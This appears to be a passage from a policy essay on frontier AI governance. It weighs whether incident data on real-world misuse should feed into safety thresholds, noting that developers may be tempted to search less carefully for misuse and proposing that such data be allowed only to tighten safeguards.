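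Incident data could also weaken safeguards directly. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. OpenAI might cite a surge in attacks using the other developer's model to argue that its own release added little risk. Developers also have a reason to look less carefully for misuse if each case they find could bring burdensome restrictions.

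The best argument for using these measures in thresholds is that tests alone can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Tests don't show what criminals do with a model, and their results become harder to interpret as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI research, already required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A perfect score on ExploitBench likewise can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model. In its October policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for lessons from incidents involving agents to shape monitoring, security and incident response.

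The case for including incident data is stronger if the data can only add caution. A documented attack could prompt new tests or tighter safeguards, but regulators could not weaken safeguards because of a lack of attacks. This rule would answer the objection about years with few recorded attacks. Safeguards might then stay in place after the danger had passed, though regulators could relax them based on controlled trials. Developers would still have a reason not to look for misuse, so the duty to report would have to come with outside checks on how they search for it.
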